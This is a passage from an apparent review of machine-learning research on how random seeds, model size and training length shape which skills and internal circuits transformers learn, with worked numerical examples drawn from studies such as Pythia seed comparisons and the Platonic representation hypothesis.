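Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result on a harder task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Each of the task's 16 outputs depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks normally learned the outputs one at a time, in sudden jumps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the right bits, the networks learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. They also found that copying attention patterns from a later checkpoint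 of a language model into an earlier one can make an ability appear early.

In the artificial tasks, the researchers knew the correct pattern in advance. Ordinary text has no single correct pattern to strengthen, so the same test would first need a theory of which pattern matters.

### Variation between seeds as evidence

Researchers can also study the variation that random seeds produce, without intervening in training. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on out-of-distribution inputs. They could predict which rule each model would follow on those inputs from its attention patterns on in-distribution inputs alone.

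In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra, one of Li's co-authors, says that a correlation across many random starts, with everything else held constant, makes a real link between structure and behaviour likely. If all the runs share the same design and training data, those factors can't explain why one run has both the structure and the behaviour while another has neither.

A correlation across runs can't rule out a common cause inside the network. Suppose half of all runs develop some early circuit. A run with the circuit has a 90 per cent chance of developing a certain attention pattern and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of following a certain rule. Without the circuit, both chances are 10 per cent. Then 82 per cent of the runs with the pattern follow the rule, compared with 18 per cent of those without it, even though deleting the pattern would not change whether a run follows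 the rule.

Li and colleagues deleted attention patterns that predicted a rule and found that some of them had been weakening it. This could happen if, for example, the circuit for a rule adds 3 to the score of an answer and an attention head that tends to form alongside it subtracts 1. The head would be a reliable sign of the rule, but deleting it would make the model follow the rule more strongly.

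Biderman and colleagues cite this study as confirming a link between a mechanism and a behaviour. That is right if "link" means that one predicts the other, which is useful for anticipating how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. But such a link doesn't mean that the mechanism produces the behaviour.

The BERT results show the opposite error. Grammatical attention did not correlate with grammar scores across the 25 seeds, but suppressing it during training lowered those scores. Comparing seeds is most informative when some runs have a structure and others lack it altogether, and all the ordinary BERT models had developed this attention.

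### Favoured, by-product or harmful

| Structure | Most likely status | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The three parts of an induction circuit | Favoured by the loss | Whether the previous-token head first had another use |
| Extra induction heads | Favoured during learning, mostly redundant afterwards | Whether large language models have them for the same reason |
| Grammatical attention in BERT | Favoured, but it delays another useful strategy | Whether grammar matters, or only attention to nearby words |
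| Class selectivity | Largely a by-product or vestigial, and harmful to accuracy in one network | Whether it lowers the training loss |
| Attention patterns that predict a rule | Undecided | Whether they share a cause with the rule or counteract it |

The evidence is strongest for the induction circuit, because Singh and colleagues could supply each part separately. There is no equally clear case of a by-product. To establish one, researchers would have to show that a structure never lowered the training loss, but the studies of class selectivity measured accuracy on new images. They could settle this by penalising selectivity only early in some runs and only late in others, then comparing the training loss, excluding the penalty, with that of runs that had no penalty. For the attention patterns, they could block the pattern from the first step in a few hundred runs and count how many still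 learn the rule.

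## Whether larger models and longer training reduce the variation

Most of the runs compared so far trained small models, and many were short. If dependence on the seed disappears as models grow or train for longer, it matters less for the models people use. Researchers have tested this for skills by counting how many runs learn each one, and for internal structure by following circuits through training and comparing representations between models.

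### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than they were trained on. In the addition task, the numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. In the counting task, the model had to list every number between two limits, with up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and the number of heads per layer, and did 200 training runs at each size for addition and 250 for counting.

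At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with some runs doing well on the longer problems and others failing. The smallest models all failed. On addition, some runs suddenly began to succeed once the models had three layers or, in models with six layers, two heads per layer. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. On counting, models with one layer never did well on longer lists at any width, despite being almost perfect on lists of the training length.

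Zhao and colleagues think a successful group appears suddenly once models reach the minimum capacity the task requires. Above that size, a model succeeds only with some probability. Their interpretation bears on a dispute about emergence, the abrupt appearance of a skill in models above a certain size. Some think a skill becomes learnable at a particular size, and others think the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.

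A worked example shows how gradual changes in probability can produce jumps. Suppose successful runs score 90, failed runs score 10, and the share of successes rises from 20 to 80 per cent over four sizes:

| Size | Successful runs | Average score | Most common score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 40% | 42 | 10 | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 58 | 90 | 39 |
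| 4 | 80% | 74 | 90 | 32 |

The average rises by 16 points with each increase in size, but a researcher who trains one model at each size will never see this steady rise. In 54 per cent of cases the four scores show a single jump, which comes at the second size in 15 per cent of all cases, at the third in 23 per cent and at the fourth in 15 per cent. In 39 per cent the score falls at least once as the model grows, and in the rest it doesn't change. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces in a small model have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one.

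The last column is relevant to the effect of model size. Results vary most between seeds when about half of the runs succeed. The standard deviation would be only 8 points at a success rate of 99 per cent, and zero if every run failed. A larger model that succeeds on some seeds can therefore be less predictable than a smaller one that always fails.

### Whether the scoring creates the two groups

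A 40-digit answer counts as wrong if any digit is wrong. If a model gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 67 per cent of the answers right. At 90 per cent per digit, it gets only 1.5 per cent right. Two runs that differ modestly in per-digit accuracy can therefore look like a success and a failure.

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues averaged the highest single-token loss in each answer over the test problems. This measure changes smoothly with the probabilities the model assigns. The runs still fell into two groups at the model sizes where accuracy had divided them most evenly, although the failed runs were more spread out on the counting task.

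They found the same with larger models. They started from trained language models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. They report 80 runs for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger of the two models.

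When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to zero, because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, one group of runs scored near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or better. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion weights reached that level at 10 per cent. At the 10 per cent mixture, the smaller model's runs also split into groups by their loss on the MMLU questions, a continuous measure (p < 0.001), but their losses on the training data formed a single smooth group.

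The larger model was more reliable by accuracy, but its loss on the exam still showed separate groups, so its runs weren't all alike.

The experiment also replaced only the top of the model, which is much less than retraining all of it. Every run inherited the same lower layers, including any circuits in them, and had to relearn how to use them. Full retraining could produce more variation, because the lower layers would differ too, or less, because the model would have far more data from which to learn the format. The experiment shows that chance can still affect what a model with over a billion weights learns, but it doesn't measure how much two complete training runs would differ.

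### When a larger model varies more

Two of Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that variation does not fall steadily as models get larger. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving as width increased.

The other result concerns grammar. To turn "the dog that can't swim will run" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gets "will the dog that can't swim run?" A simpler but incorrect rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can't the dog that swim will run?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both rules, together with other sentences, 90 per cent of which had a structure that favoured the correct rule. They trained models from 80 seeds at each size.

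With three layers, the runs clustered around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The smaller models applied neither rule consistently, so they resembled one another. The larger ones could follow a rule exactly, which exposed the difference between runs that had learned different rules.

### Why larger models might learn more reliably

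Baherwani and colleagues studied language models of the five Pythia sizes that van der Wal and colleagues had analysed, with ten seeds per size and a complete pre-training run for each seed. In one test, the prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, so there is clearer evidence that larger models fail less often than that they never fail.

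Baherwani and colleagues also investigated what the models were missing just before they learned the skill:

1. They found the first saved copy of a model that answered correctly, and the copy saved before it.
2. They recorded every head's attention pattern in the later copy.
3. They imposed these patterns on the earlier copy, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
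4. They imposed the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two copies, so attention was the bottleneck and the rest of the earlier model was almost ready to perform the task. But the later copy had computed the attention patterns from the same prompt, and a pattern that points to the right token supplies part of the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the earlier model was close to producing such a pattern by itself.

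Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so that more heads make success more likely. Suppose each head has a 5 per cent chance of finding the pattern during training, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of H heads finds it is

1 − 0.95ᴴ

which is 34 per cent for 8 heads, 56 per cent for 16 and 96 per cent for 64. In their artificial tasks, adding heads did consistently lower the final loss. Adding layers did not always help: on one task that a single layer solved reliably, models with eight or twelve layers failed within 10,000 steps.

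If this account is right, a larger model is more likely to learn a given skill, but it is harder to predict where in the network the skill will be located. For example, increasing the number of heads per layer from 12 to 64 raises the number of possible placements of an induction circuit from 144 to 4,096.

The tests by Baherwani and colleagues are narrow, mostly using a single prompt for each skill because different prompts became solvable at different times. When they compared the 16 most important heads for different versions of the copying prompt in the models with 410 million weights, the heads shared by two versions made up 23 per cent of the heads important for either, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen heads. A model may therefore learn a skill in several steps that researchers can't detect with a single prompt.

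### Late learners and lasting differences

Longer training should reduce variation if the unsuccessful runs have just not learned the skill yet. Suppose a run that lacks a skill has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring it in every 10,000 steps. After 30,000 steps, 51 per cent of runs still lack it, and the seeds look sharply divided. After 140,000 steps, only 4 per cent still lack it. But if the unsuccessful runs have learned a different rule that fits the training data equally well, as in the grammar task, extra steps may change nothing.

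Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds at each of the same Pythia sizes. For every context, they compared the probabilities p and q that two models gave to each possible next token s, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

This measure is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. At first, the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Between about steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike because they all learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use the context, and afterwards slowly became more alike again. Their loss fell almost continuously throughout.

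Two models can improve while their predictions diverge. Suppose there are four possible next words and the right one is A. Two models that give each word 25 per cent have a divergence of zero and a loss of 1.39 each. Later, both give A 40 per cent, but one also gives B 40 per cent and the other gives C 40 per cent, with 10 per cent for each remaining word. Each model's loss has fallen to 0.92, and the divergence between them has risen to 0.42.

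The final convergence was faster in larger models. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they started. On rare tokens, models ended further apart than they started. The final convergence began at about the time induction heads formed, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads stabilise training, though the timing alone can't establish this.

This is some of the best evidence that model size and training length both reduce variation in full language models. However, it covers only models with up to 410 million weights and a test set of 4,662 tokens. It also compares only outputs, so the models could have become more alike in their predictions without becoming more alike internally.

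### Circuits that change heads during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined whether internal structure settles down in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They extracted circuits from copies of Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, saved over the course of 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

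Individual heads changed function while performance stayed steady. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head helped the model continue sequences such as days of the week until near the end of training, when it stopped just as a head in the last layer started doing this.

The way the models solved the task changed much less. When a prompt mentions two people and repeats one name, some heads detect the repetition, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third set favours the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much the result depended on each step in models with 160 million weights or more. All three steps stayed important once the circuit had formed. Their scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step.

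These swaps look like the neutral changes described earlier, since one head replaces another without visible harm. But Tigges and colleagues didn't test whether each swap left the training loss unchanged, or whether the new head was slightly better.

They also found that larger models kept more of the same components from one saved copy to the next. Their score was the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Part of the difference may come from circuit size, because larger models had larger circuits. Replacing one component in a circuit of ten gives a score of 9/11, or 0.82, while replacing one in a circuit of 40 gives 39/41, or 0.95. Repeated extractions from the same model can also find different components, which would make a stable circuit look unstable.

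Tigges and colleagues, unlike Baherwani and colleagues, found that beyond a certain size, models learned the tasks after about the same number of tokens. On the task with two names, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights were fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion were no faster than the one with 160 million. Both findings could be right if the benefit of size levels off at a few hundred million weights, but Tigges and colleagues compared one run per size, so some of the differences could be luck.

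### Late replacement

Longer training can also replace a solution that already fits the data. In grokking, for example, a network first memorises the training answers and later switches to a general rule. Weight decay can cause such a change even when the training loss is almost flat.

Suppose a network has n training examples and can answer them in two ways. A memorising circuit has a separate weight for each example, while a general circuit multiplies two parts and serves every example. If memorisation supplies a share x of each correct output of 1, its n weights have squares that add up to nx². The general circuit supplies 1 − x, which needs two parts whose squares add up to at least 2(1 − x). All values of x fit the data equally well, but weight decay favours the one that minimises

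nx² + 2(1 − x)

which is x = 1/n. With 100 examples, pure memorisation has a total of 100, while the best division has a total of about 2 and leaves memorisation with only 1 per cent of the output. The transfer happens because decay keeps the memorising weights slightly too small. The error that remains strengthens the general circuit, which takes over as the memorising weights shrink.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found a similar sequence in modular addition. Their network memorised its examples, then gradually learned the clock algorithm, and finally lost the memorised solution. The new circuit was growing well before accuracy on new examples jumped. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition and counting models until the models converged on the training data, but grokking shows that a network can keep changing after that point. Some of their unsuccessful runs might have succeeded with more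 training.

A useful ability can disappear in the same way. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that small transformers first learned to use examples in the prompt, then lost this ability and relied on information stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. In 2025 they reported that the two strategies shared some parts, so each made the other easier to form even though they also competed. These results count against the idea that the first successful circuit becomes fixed. A developer who tested such a model midway through training would have wrongly expected the final model to use examples in the prompt. The results don't show that large language models lose the ability too, and the models in Tigges and colleagues' study generally kept each skill once they had learned it.

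### Whether capable models represent the world alike

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. If so, differences between seeds should also shrink as models grow.

A common test uses about 1,000 images with captions. For each pair, researchers find the ten images that a vision model represents as most similar to the image, and the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to the caption. They then count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten images. For unrelated models, about 1 per cent would match.

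*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can inflate other similarity scores. With a fixed number of examples, CKA gives wider models higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

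They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs many times, so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and finding the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and it counts as zero if s is below τ. Suppose s rises from 0.30 in a small model to 0.45 in a large one, while τ rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.21, so the apparent convergence has vanished.

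In tests on 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between capability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation between capability and matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which items are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

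*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly on the overall layout of sentences and less well on close neighbours. This is almost the reverse of the emphasis in the earlier comparison, but that one was between language and vision rather than between language models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that the measures of local and overall similarity compare different things, so a contrast between them isn't purely one of scale.

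The link between a language model's ability and how closely it matches a vision model also depends on the captions used. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. With detailed captions, models that did better on MMLU matched the vision model more closely (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, and was not statistically significant with a third set. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with the match. The overlap in neighbours was above 0.3 between vision and language models with good captions, and about 0.5 between models of the same type.

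An overlap of 0.5 is far above chance, but half of the nearest neighbours still differ. These studies also compare different models, not repeated runs of one training procedure. Runs that share an architecture and data probably agree at least as much as models that share neither, so the results make it plausible that capable models from different seeds group things in similar ways. However, they provide little evidence about the circuits that use those groupings.

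Evidence about those internal parts is less favourable to convergence. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers matched less well across seeds in deeper models. Their models had 7 to 124 million weights. The fairest comparison is between the models with two, four and eight layers, because the 12-layer models also trained on different text and on 9 billion tokens instead of 2 billion. These results don't show whether the trend continues in models with 100 layers.

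In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued that a network can produce the right outputs with a "fractured entangled representation", in which one concept is split among unrelated parts and those parts also affect other concepts. They compared small networks that each generate a single image. Some had evolved as people repeatedly chose the images they liked, and others were trained with SGD to reproduce the same images. The evolved networks were much more orderly inside. The comparison suggests that good outputs don't guarantee a tidy or shared internal structure, but it didn't measure variation between seeds, and single-image networks are weak evidence about large language models.

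### The sizes that nobody repeats in public

Developers rarely publish several complete training runs of a frontier model that differ only in the seed. Cost is an obvious reason, because even a failure that occurs in one run in ten takes about 30 runs to detect reliably. The studies of complete language models described here train from several seeds only up to 410 million weights, and even the seven-billion-weight models that Madaan and colleagues trained ten times are small by current standards.

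Extrapolating from these studies is risky because the effect of size depends on the skill. A large model can easily learn to copy a sequence, and will probably do so with most seeds. A skill that has only just appeared in a developer's largest model is more like the middle of the worked example, where one run succeeds and the next may fail. The developer has trained that model only once, so can't tell which of its newest abilities a second run would also have learned.
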